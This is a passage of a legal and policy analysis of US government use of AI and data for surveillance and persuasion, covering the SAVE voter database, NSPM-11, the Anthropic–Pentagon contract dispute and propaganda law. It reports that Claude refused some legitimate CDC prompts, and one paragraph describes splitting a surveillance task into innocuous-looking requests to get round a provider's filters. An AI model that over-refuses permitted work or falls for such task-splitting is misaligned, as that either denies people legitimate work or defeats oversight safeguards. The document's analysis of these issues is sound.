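A second major case concerns Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a DHS system that officials once used to check, one person at a time, whether an immigrant qualified for a benefit. In 2025 the department added bulk searches, Social Security data and the records of American-born citizens, and states began running their voter rolls through it. By April 2026, before a final judgment in the case, the system had checked more than 60 million voters and flagged 21,000 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,900.

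Some of the people the system flagged were citizens. *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (Joffe-Block, 2026) describes one of them, Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager. Texas election officials removed him from the rolls when he didn't answer a letter in time, and reinstated him after he showed them his passport. Since voting isn't a federal benefit, the matching rules probably gave him no right to independent verification before he was removed.

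On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the expanded federal database used to check citizenship violated the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act. DHS and the Social Security Administration had published the required notices only after they had made the changes and the plaintiffs had sued. She found that the agencies "knew that the database violates those statutory protections" (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). DHS's general counsel accused the left of fighting to stop the department "from solving problems they insist do not exist".

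An appeals court refused to pause a judge's ruling that the SAVE database was unlawful (EPIC's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database*). But on 25 September the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to let the government use the system again for now (CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*). NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the decision also let DHS use SAVE to compile lists of adult citizens in each state. The government could therefore run the database during the midterm elections despite the judge's ruling.

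Courts have ruled both ways in other cases. In March 2025 a judge refused to block DOGE's access to Treasury data, ruling that an increased risk of a leak didn't justify an injunction. A Maryland judge blocked DOGE's access to Social Security records, but the Supreme Court lifted her injunction that June. She has since let the plaintiffs gather evidence on whether DOGE flouted her orders and refused a government request to halt the evidence gathering, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

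### How immigration agencies monitor social media

Immigration enforcement already combines pooled records, purchased data and AI monitoring. In March 2025 the State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a programme that uses AI to scan foreigners' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those who appear to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. DHS set up a task force to search foreign students' online posts for grounds to revoke their visas. Freedom House's *Trump’s Immigration Crackdown Is Built on AI Surveillance* reports that over 1,500 students lost their status or had it changed within three months, often with little explanation, and that the government restored many students' status after court challenges. The administration also planned to collect the social media identifiers of more than 33 million people.

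DHS has confirmed that it uses digital tools to search visa and green card applicants' posts for "extremist" rhetoric or "antisemitic activity". Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) reports that the department's contractors advertise that they can scan millions of posts and summarise the findings with AI, and it questions how the department would define "extremist" and "antisemitic". A model that treats criticism of a government as support for terrorism would repeat that mistake in every file.

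Contracts and official inventories show other tools ICE uses. It has been a customer of Clearview AI, which matches faces against images copied from the internet. In April 2025 it awarded the software company Palantir about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a platform for selecting people to deport and tracking their removal. DHS's public inventory of AI uses includes a Palantir tool that summarises and translates tips from the public with large language models. Such entries give a tool's purpose, but generally not how many people's records it processes.

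The government justifies the monitoring as a way to combat terrorism, antisemitism and illegal immigration, and any country may vet the people it admits. The Privacy Act doesn't cover most of the people officials are trying to assess, because visa holders and green-card applicants are neither citizens nor permanent residents. But it protects permanent residents such as Mahmoud Khalil and Mohsen Mahdawi, Columbia University students whom immigration agents detained after they took part in pro-Palestinian activism. It also protects Americans who reply to a foreign student's posts. A tool that reads a whole conversation also collects their replies, and the agency may need the Act's law enforcement exception to keep them.

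### Would the Act stop a list of likely protesters?

In the first test case, whether the list is legal depends heavily on which agency makes it. If the Department of Education bought phone locations and asked a model which student borrowers would join a march, the list would almost certainly break the First Amendment rule, because predicting attendance at a march isn't part of any law enforcement work the department does. Avoiding searches by name wouldn't help, since under *Albright* the rule applies regardless of how the agency retrieves the record.

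The department's lawyers might argue that a forecast doesn't describe how anyone "exercises" a right, because the march hasn't happened yet. This argument seems weak because the model would base its forecast on posts and visits to earlier rallies, and the rule covers records of those. A public post also isn't express permission for the government to keep a file on its author.

ICE would have a much better defence if it made a list of people likely to protest against ICE. It could say that it was protecting its officers from attack, which is an authorised activity. A court should then ask whether each record is pertinent to that purpose. A post threatening to ram a government car clearly is, but a schoolteacher's plan to hold a sign isn't. ICE might reply that it can't identify the few dangerous people without examining everyone, which the 1973 committee called a dragnet. If judges accepted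 that reply, the exception would allow most of what the rule prohibits.

The Act would make it harder to add other agencies' files. To identify a phone's owner, ICE might want to compare the phone's overnight location with the addresses in a benefits database. Another department would need a routine use or a specific written request before it could share those addresses. A routine use must be compatible with the purpose for which the records were collected, and it is hard to argue that monitoring protesters is compatible with providing food benefits. For records held within DHS, ICE could rely on the exception for employees who need a record for their work.

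Someone on the list would have trouble finding out, because ICE could exempt its investigative files from the right of access. ICE would still have to publish a notice describing the system in general terms. An official who wilfully ran the system without that notice would commit a misdemeanour with a maximum fine of $5,000, and the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute.

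## What do AI policies and contracts with AI companies forbid?

Most of the rules discussed so far, including the Privacy Act, don't mention AI, but the executive branch has also issued policies specifically for AI. Some apply to national security systems (computer systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command or weapons), and others to the rest of the government. A few AI companies wrote further limits into their terms for the Pentagon, which led to the dispute of early 2026.

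### What the 2024 framework prohibited

President Biden's memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), is known as NSM-25. It told agencies to put powerful AI to use while respecting privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The specific bans were in a separate framework issued alongside it. Several of them protected citizens, because national security agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose of:

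- profiling, targeting or tracking people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, such as free expression and assembly
- unlawfully suppressing or burdening free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantaging people because of traits such as race, sex or religion
- inferring someone's emotional state from data about them, without a lawful and justified reason
- inferring someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
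- circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader

The ban on profiling describes the first test case, the list of likely protesters, almost exactly. But the word "solely" weakens it, just as it weakens the intelligence agencies' rule on purchased data. The two bans that contain the word "unlawfully" added little to existing law, while the ban on inferring emotions went further than any general federal statute. It could have restricted the second test case too, if an intelligence agency had wanted its chatbot to infer a citizen's mood before choosing an argument.

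### What NSPM-11 put in its place

President Trump's replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has no comparable list. Its main protection for citizens is a paragraph on accountability that bars national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, to embed ideological bias, or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities".

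Banning "unlawful" surveillance adds nothing, because it was already illegal. Banning "unauthorized" surveillance might add a little, since an analyst who ignores an agency's internal rules acts without authorization even if no statute applies. But the agency itself grants that authorization, so if agencies are right that they can buy phone locations without a warrant, an agency head could approve the protest list without breaking this ban.

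The memorandum also requires AI use to be consistent with the Constitution, privacy law, and "United States civil liberties". An official could cite the last phrase in refusing to make the list, but officials who wanted to make it could answer that the courts define civil liberties and have not forbidden the list.

The bans on censorship and ideological bias may be stricter, because they aren't limited to unlawful conduct. A chatbot that argues only for the president's policy could be called ideologically biased. But the memorandum doesn't define ideological bias, and the administration has mostly used the term to criticise models it considers left-wing.

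Commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations, but the paragraph names nobody to check on them and sets no penalty. The memorandum's last clause says that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. In June 2026 citizens lost a list that an inspector general or a congressional committee could compare with an agency's conduct, but they didn't lose a right to sue, because presidents put this clause in almost every directive of this kind. It is much easier for investigators to establish whether an agency profiled people solely for protesting than whether a programme was consistent with civil liberties in general.

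The privacy group EPIC dismissed the civil liberties language as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In the administration's view, the 2024 rules were part of an "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's adoption of AI, and the chain of command, which runs up to an elected president, provides the accountability.

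### The policy due in September

NSPM-11 left the details to a later policy on governing AI in national security systems, which was to include reporting requirements. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had 90 days to issue it, until 3 September 2026. The committee was being reorganised at the time. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reported on 15 June that the president had signed a policy to re-establish it.

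It is unclear whether they met the deadline. Neither body appears to have announced a policy by early December, but they could have issued one without publishing it. A classified annex was due the same day and would not be public.

The delay in replacing the 2024 framework matters because NSPM-11 rescinded it immediately. Unless agencies have received an unpublished policy, no government-wide document now lists what they may not do to citizens with AI in a national security system. Individual departments still have AI policies, but they must rewrite these under the memorandum once the new guidance is issued.

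### Civilian agencies and M-25-21

Civilian agencies follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget. It regulates how agencies use AI but leaves it to other laws to determine what they may use it for. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact in writing. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who run it, keep a human in charge and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and they are supposed to stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet the requirements.

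An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these steps for a particular system by finding in writing that the step would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. These waivers are therefore more visible than most exceptions in intelligence law, but the officer who grants them works for the agency that wants the system.

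M-25-21 doesn't cover AI used as part of a national security system. If ICE made the protest list on an ordinary law enforcement system, the memorandum would probably treat the model as high-impact, because it presumes that risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement qualify. ICE might argue that its officers, not the model, decide whom to investigate. But if the FBI made the same list on an intelligence system, M-25-21 wouldn't apply, and the FBI would have to consider only NSPM-11 and its own rules.

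The memorandum does even less to limit the second test case, a chatbot that tries to change a citizen's mind. The chatbot makes no decision about that citizen's benefits, liberty or legal status, so it probably isn't high-impact.

### How the contract dispute began

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were stricter than these policies in one respect, because they banned mass surveillance of Americans whether or not the law allowed it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance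 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude's use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

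Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not caught up with AI. He also gave the department a technical reason for the surveillance restriction, which was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He presented the restriction as a judgement about how the model behaves and fails.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

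Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

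### The litigation so far

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. The California case concerned a 2010 law that lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, had denied it a fair process, and had no reasonable basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. By then, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it, according to news reports.

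The Pentagon won the Washington case, which concerned a 2018 law on supply-chain security. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during what it called an active military conflict. On 25 September, it ruled 2–1 that Hegseth had acted within his powers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing work the department thought the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work.

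On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

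Neither case will decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and Lin took the same view. If Anthropic won both cases in full, the government would have to stop punishing it, but the Pentagon could still buy all its models from companies that allow any lawful use.

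### OpenAI's terms and the eight companies

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, but the part OpenAI published also refers to the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333. After critics objected that these references only restated the law, the two sides added a clause in early March that bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, "consistent with applicable laws". The clause also states that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberately tracking or monitoring US persons, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the system unless the contract was changed again.

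The mention of bought data matters because it covers the first test case, and agencies maintain that buying such data is legal. Read literally, the clause therefore restricts the Pentagon more than the law does. But the words "consistent with applicable laws" allow a narrower reading, in which the Pentagon promises to avoid only the domestic surveillance that those laws already forbid. The sentence about bought data would then add almost nothing, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless. That favours the broader reading, but a court could consider it only if OpenAI or the Pentagon brought a dispute.

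In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put AI on its classified networks for lawful operational use. Anthropic was not among them. The department did not publish the contracts, so it is unclear whether the other seven obtained a clause like OpenAI's.

The table compares how these rules would treat the two test cases.

| Rule | Whom it binds | List of likely protesters | Chatbot promoting a policy |
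|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework (rescinded) | National security agencies | Banned if based solely on protected activity | Allowed, with limits on inferring emotions |
| NSPM-11 | National security agencies | Banned if "unauthorized or unlawful" | Allowed, unless it counts as "ideological bias" |
| M-25-21 | Agencies using AI outside national security systems | Allowed after testing and an impact assessment, or with a waiver | Allowed, probably without the high-impact safeguards |
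| Anthropic's two restrictions | The Pentagon, while it accepted them | Banned if it counts as mass surveillance | Not covered |
| OpenAI's surveillance clause | The Pentagon | Probably banned if deliberate | Not covered |
| Lawful-use clause alone | The Pentagon | Depends on other law | Depends on other law |

The last column received little attention during the dispute. Anthropic had agreed to give up most of its restrictions, and neither of the two it kept was about persuasion. Even if Hegseth had accepted its offer in full, those two restrictions would not have barred the Pentagon from using a chatbot to campaign for a policy.

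### Can a contract freeze the law?

A lawful-use clause normally permits more uses when the law becomes more permissive. But OpenAI argued that later changes could not loosen the limits in its agreement, because the agreement refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing.

Contracts can tie the government to a particular version of a law or policy if the wording is clear. OpenAI's agreement cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its 2023 date, which probably ties the department to that version for this contract. This now matters because NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The agreement's references to surveillance law are less clear. It names the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but 1978 is the year Congress passed the Act, and Congress has amended it many times. A court could take the reference to mean the Act as it stands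 when the Pentagon uses the model.

The repeal of FISA's Title VII in June 2026 removed the court-order rules for targeting Americans abroad. If OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon refers to the Act as it stood in March, the Pentagon may still have a contractual obligation to OpenAI to follow those rules when it uses OpenAI's models for such work. That obligation ended with the repeal if the agreement refers to current law.

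A frozen clause could only add protection, because the Pentagon must also obey any stricter law passed later. But the clause would last only as long as both sides wanted to keep it. The company and the Pentagon can amend the agreement without telling the public, and the government can usually end a contract for its own convenience. NSPM-11 also directs national security agencies to terminate contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies. A company that insisted on the 2026 rules after the president had relaxed them might worry about fitting that description.

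### Could a company tell that the Pentagon had broken the terms?

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual and that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The government version of the model includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. After delivery, Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or switch it off.

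These facts helped Anthropic in court because they undermined the claim that it might sabotage Claude during a battle. But they also mean its ban on mass surveillance depended on the Pentagon's honesty, or on someone inside the department telling the company about a breach.

OpenAI's arrangement is meant to give it more control. It runs its models in the cloud, operates its own safety filters, and involves employees with security clearances in the work. Amodei told his staff that this safety layer was "safety theater", though he was describing a competitor that had just won the business his company had lost. A company that filters prompts can detect more than one that sees none of them. OpenAI's filters would probably detect a request to rank a million Americans by how likely they are to protest.

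A careful user could get around an AI company's restrictions on surveillance by splitting the work into requests that might each look harmless. For example, an analyst could ask the model to summarise posts in one session and match phone locations to addresses in another, then rank the results with ordinary software. Even a plainly worded request doesn't show whether the people involved are Americans or whether a judge has approved the surveillance. Employees who might know this are bound by secrecy rules, so they could report a breach to their managers or the department but could not describe it to the people affected.

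NSPM-11 may also restrict the filters. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can stop the military from using an AI system it relies on, impair that system, or make material changes to it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether that condition applies to all three actions or only to material changes. If it applies to all three, OpenAI can keep a filter that the Pentagon has approved, but otherwise even an approved filter could violate the policy if it blocks any request. Training a model to refuse illegal orders would raise the same question.

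Companies also have little incentive to look for breaches. In his memorandum recommending the designation, Michael held it against Anthropic that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask how their models are used.

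### Should companies set these limits at all?

The Pentagon argues that AI companies should not set their own limits on surveillance. Officials say Americans don't need such limits because law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of them. In their view, a company's ban is redundant unless it goes further than the law, in which case a private business is making national security policy in place of elected officials. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. AFPI's Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

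The department also objects on practical grounds. Michael warned in his memorandum that AI models are easy to manipulate and that an unfriendly supplier could hide biases in one or disable it during combat. He later said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. He also complained that the company had used the negotiations for publicity and become increasingly hostile in the press. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

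Parts of this argument are convincing. No commander should have to call a company for permission during an attack. The Pentagon also can't be certain that a supplier hasn't trained a model to refuse certain work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. Nothing in the record suggests malice, but the incident shows that a supplier's safeguards can obstruct legitimate public work.

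These objections have less force against the ban on mass surveillance. Analysing the lives of millions of Americans is rarely so urgent that minutes matter. The government also conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so the main difference was its distrust of Anthropic. And a supplier has a veto only if the customer can't go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and two months after the designation the department had agreements with eight.

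The weakest part of the Pentagon's case is its claim that existing law is enough. No court has directly decided whether agencies can buy Americans' phone locations without a warrant, and the intelligence rules set no general limit on analysis. Officials who think the law already forbids everything Anthropic wanted to forbid would lose little by accepting the company's wording, except the argument over who interprets it. That matters to them because a company might define "mass surveillance" broadly.

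The democratic objection is stronger, because Anthropic's executives are not elected and a different company might use the same power to block surveillance of real terrorists or to favour one party. But the objection applies just as much to a company that drops its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of its own in private negotiations, and if it had dropped the surveillance ban too, the Americans protected by the ban would have had no say.

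## Do anti-propaganda laws cover AI-generated government messages?

The main limit on what an agency may say to citizens through an AI model is the propaganda rider, a clause that Congress attaches to its annual spending laws. The rider applies to AI-generated messages just as it applies to leaflets, but it lets agencies say almost anything in their own name. Neither Anthropic's restrictions nor OpenAI's surveillance clause limits what agencies may say to citizens through a model.

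### What the rider forbids

The rider bars agencies from spending public money, directly or through a contractor, on "publicity or propaganda" inside the United States unless Congress has already authorised it. Messages for foreign audiences fall under other laws, such as the Smith-Mundt Act. *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda*, a summary by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, identifies the current version as section 718 of a spending act for fiscal year 2026. That year ended in September, but a stopgap law funds agencies until 11 December, according to the Peterson Foundation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's text of the *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* carries over the conditions of the 2026 acts, so the rider should still apply. Congress will have to include it again in the next full-year law, as it has routinely since 1951.

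Congress has never defined "publicity or propaganda". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, recounts the 1951 debates over the rider in *Expenditure of Appropriated Funds for Informational Video News Releases* (2004). Some supporters objected to officials steering public opinion, and cited a rally that the Department of Agriculture had organised for the administration's farm programme. Others objected to waste, such as a publication called "Raccoons of North and Middle America". Opponents feared that the vague wording would stop pamphlets on raising children or a school film about atomic energy.

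GAO has had to supply the missing definition by ruling on complaints. It reads the rider as a ban on three kinds of material.

| Category | GAO's test | A breach | Something GAO allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-aggrandisement | Publicity meant to inflate the importance of an agency or official | An advisory committee hired a publicity expert, though its only job was to advise the president (1986) | The White House drug office called its director the "Drug Czar" (2005) |
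| Purely partisan material | No connection with official duties, or a design to help a party or candidate | The Education Department paid for research into whether news stories showed the Republican Party as committed to education (2005) | Medicare advertisements that left out important details (2004) |
| Covert propaganda | The intended audience can't tell that the government is the source | Agencies supplied television stations with ready-made news stories (2004 and 2005) | The Pentagon briefed retired officers who worked as television analysts (2009) |

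The first two tests are hard for an agency to fail. In 2010, for example, GAO cleared HealthReform.gov, a government website that argued for President Obama's health bill while Congress was debating it. GAO reasoned that the site promoted the bill and wasn't designed to persuade anyone of the health department's own importance.

### The fake reporters of 2004 and 2005

Agencies under both parties had long sent television stations video news releases, the broadcast version of a press release. Many included a finished story that a station could air unchanged. One about new Medicare drug benefits ended with "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting." A government contractor had hired Ryan, and officials had approved her script. In May 2004 GAO ruled that such stories were covert propaganda, because viewers would think a news organisation had made them.

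The White House drug office had done the same thing on a larger scale. Its stories reached more than 22 million households on nearly 300 stations, according to GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy--Video News Release* (2005). The office replied that the stations knew where the stories came from, and that Congress had told it to change young people's attitudes to drugs, partly through "news media outreach". GAO rejected both arguments because the audience was the viewers, who didn't know the source, and because permission to work with the media didn't allow the office to hide its role. So even an agency with a legal duty to persuade people must tell them that the message comes from the agency.

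The third case is the closest to an AI campaign because it involved tailoring. The Education Department paid $38,421 for a story about free tutoring, again with Karen Ryan, and asked its contractor for a localised message for each of 30 markets. In *Department of Education--No Child Left Behind Act Video News Release* (2005), GAO objected to the missing source, not to the 30 versions. The department said the story contained only facts. GAO answered that a story about the government is no longer purely factual if it hides that the government made it, since people need to know the source to judge how far to believe it.

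### Why the Justice Department disagreed

The Office of Legal Counsel sided with the department in a 2004 opinion, noting that the rider bans "propaganda", which dictionaries define as promoting a view or cause. GAO's earlier covert propaganda cases had involved both concealment and advocacy. In one, the State Department had secretly paid consultants to write newspaper articles supporting its Central America policy. In the office's view, an agency that hides its role but only explains a programme has not produced propaganda.

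In February 2005 the head of GAO warned agencies to label their news stories. The Office of Legal Counsel replied a few weeks later in *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases* (2005), a memorandum to every general counsel in the executive branch. The memorandum restated the 2004 view and added that GAO's legal advice doesn't bind agencies because GAO belongs to the legislative branch. The White House spokesman defended the continued use of the videos as a way to give people factual information, according to Roll Call's *Democrats Blast OMB Memos on ‘Propaganda’* (2005).

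Congress backed GAO that May by requiring any "prepackaged news story" to carry a clear notice of the agency behind it. The Justice Department acknowledges in its published edition of the 2004 opinion that this statute supersedes the opinion. But the requirement covers only news stories, so the two offices' disagreement about the rider itself still matters for chatbots. It is also unclear whether the requirement still applies, because Congress put it in an emergency spending law for 2005.

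The Office of Legal Counsel has a fair point about the ordinary meaning of "propaganda". However, its distinction between informing and advocating is hard to apply, and it conceded that an agency can advocate a view by selecting facts. AI models make the distinction even harder to apply, because in the large British experiment they persuaded people most effectively by piling up facts. A chatbot that gave only the favourable facts about a new tariff, without asking anyone to support it, could pass as informational while changing more minds than an open appeal.

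Agencies follow the Office of Legal Counsel when it disagrees with GAO, and the Justice Department would have to bring any prosecution. An agency could therefore rely on an official opinion to defend an unlabelled but factual chatbot, but not to defend hidden advocacy. The Office of Legal Counsel itself warned in 1988 that the law forbids "covert attempts to mold opinion through the undisclosed use of third parties".

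### The clean water campaign

GAO applied the rider to social media in 2015, after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) campaigned for a rule on which streams and wetlands federal law protects. The EPA used Thunderclap, a service that posted one message from many people's accounts at once. Volunteers signed up on a page that carried the agency's name. On 29 September 2014, the service posted the EPA's message from 980 accounts, with a potential audience of about 1.8 million. The message began "Clean water is important to me" and expressed support for the EPA's efforts.

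GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015) found that this was covert propaganda. The volunteers knew who had written the message, but their friends and followers saw what looked like a personal opinion. GAO cleared a second EPA campaign that also gave people ready-made tweets, because those tweets ended with the agency's Twitter handle, @EPAWater.

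The EPA (2016) rejected the finding. It argued that the volunteers had chosen to join and could rewrite the message freely, so they were adopting a view rather than delivering one. It also cited GAO's 2009 decision on a Pentagon programme that gave retired officers talking points, meetings and travel before they discussed the war on television. GAO had found no violation because the Pentagon had not engaged the officers to deliver its message. The EPA thought it odd that GAO had cleared a multimillion-dollar programme but faulted one that cost almost nothing.

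GAO had the better argument about how readers would take the message. The EPA wrote in the voice of a private citizen and referred to itself in the third person, which makes sense only if readers are meant to think someone else is speaking. The EPA was right, though, that "covert" is a strong word for a campaign it advertised in public, and people often share other people's slogans.

A language model would make this kind of campaign harder to spot. Someone who saw the same sentence on three friends' pages in 2014 might have guessed that it was organised, but a model could write 980 different posts, each in the style of the person posting it. GAO's reasoning would still apply, because readers wouldn't know that an agency had written the posts. An agency could lower its legal risk by having the model suggest talking points and letting supporters write their own posts, which is closer to what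 the Pentagon did. Paying those supporters would still be risky. In 2005 GAO found that a contract for favourable commentary on an education law involved covert propaganda, even though the commentator sincerely supported the law.

### Lobbying and publicity experts

A second rider, section 715 of the 2015 spending act, bars agencies from asking the public to lobby Congress. GAO finds a breach if a bill is pending and the agency clearly appeals to the public to contact members of Congress about it. The EPA failed this test as well, because one of its blog posts linked to two environmental groups' pages with buttons that led to forms for writing to Congress.

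The EPA called the ruling unworkable because it made an agency responsible for pages that other people could change. That objection would be weaker for an agency's own chatbot. If the chatbot produced a message urging a user to call her senator about a pending bill, GAO would probably attribute the message to the agency, even if no official had written or approved it. Instructing the chatbot not to mention Congress would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

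The Anti-Lobbying Act of 1919 overlaps with this rider. It bars agencies from using appropriated money for an advertisement, letter or "other device" intended to influence a member of Congress on legislation, and since 2002 it has also covered attempts to influence other officials. A chatbot seems to fit that description easily. But the Justice Department reads the Act as banning only substantial "grass roots" campaigns, with a rough threshold of $50,000 set in 1989. The department isn't known to have prosecuted anyone under the Act before civil fines replaced its criminal penalties.

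A spending threshold made some sense when agencies had to pay for printing and postage. At the token prices assumed earlier, a conversation with seven 300-word replies from a model costs about 14 cents. An agency could hold more than 350,000 such conversations for $50,000, not counting the cost of staff and of finding people to talk to.

A 1913 law also forbids agencies to pay a "publicity expert" unless Congress has appropriated money for one. GAO has applied it narrowly because agencies need press officers and nobody has defined the term. The law restricts AI-written publicity even less, since an agency that uses a model to write publicity is buying software rather than hiring an expert.

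### How a breach becomes an Antideficiency Act violation

The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend more than Congress has made available. Congress has made nothing available for propaganda, so GAO treats any spending on it as a violation of that Act too. The agency must then report the violation to the president and Congress and send GAO a copy. Responsible officials face discipline, which can include suspension or removal. Those who broke the law knowingly and wilfully can be fined up to $5,000 and imprisoned for up to two years.

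Protect Democracy notes that GAO recognises no minimum amount for similar spending bans, and that a single retweet can violate them. A covert chatbot message that cost a fraction of a cent would therefore break the law, just as a covert television campaign would.

In practice, an agency can disagree with GAO, which has no power to make it accept a finding. The EPA told Congress in a letter that no violation had occurred, so it had disciplined nobody. GAO's decisions can also come late. In May 2026, its *Department of Homeland Security—Application of an Appropriations Act Prohibition* (2026) found that the department had violated a different spending ban, and with it the Antideficiency Act, by creating its Disinformation Governance Board in 2022. Prosecutors have five years to bring such cases, so they had about one year left when the decision was issued.

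### The shutdown banners

The most prominent recent dispute over the rider didn't involve AI. When the government shut down in October 2025, many agencies blamed the Democrats on their websites. On 2 October, the nonprofit Democracy Defenders Fund asked GAO to investigate, according to a news story reposted by Portside. The advocacy group Common Cause (2025) later complained to GAO that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had announced that its critical work would continue "during the Democrat-led government shutdown", and sent a similar complaint about the Department of Agriculture. Housing Secretary Scott Turner defended the messages, saying "this is not about propaganda" and that the aim was to let Americans know what was going on.

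Other complaints went to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates illegal political activity by federal employees under the Hatch Act. Public Citizen filed 11 complaints in the first days of the shutdown, but the office had furloughed the unit that handles such cases (Cronkite News, 2025). Democracy Forward's *Potential violations of the Hatch Act* (2025) raised the matter with the office again in December. The following September, the office declined to discipline any agency but warned against "derogatory" messages, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Watchdog won't discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts*.

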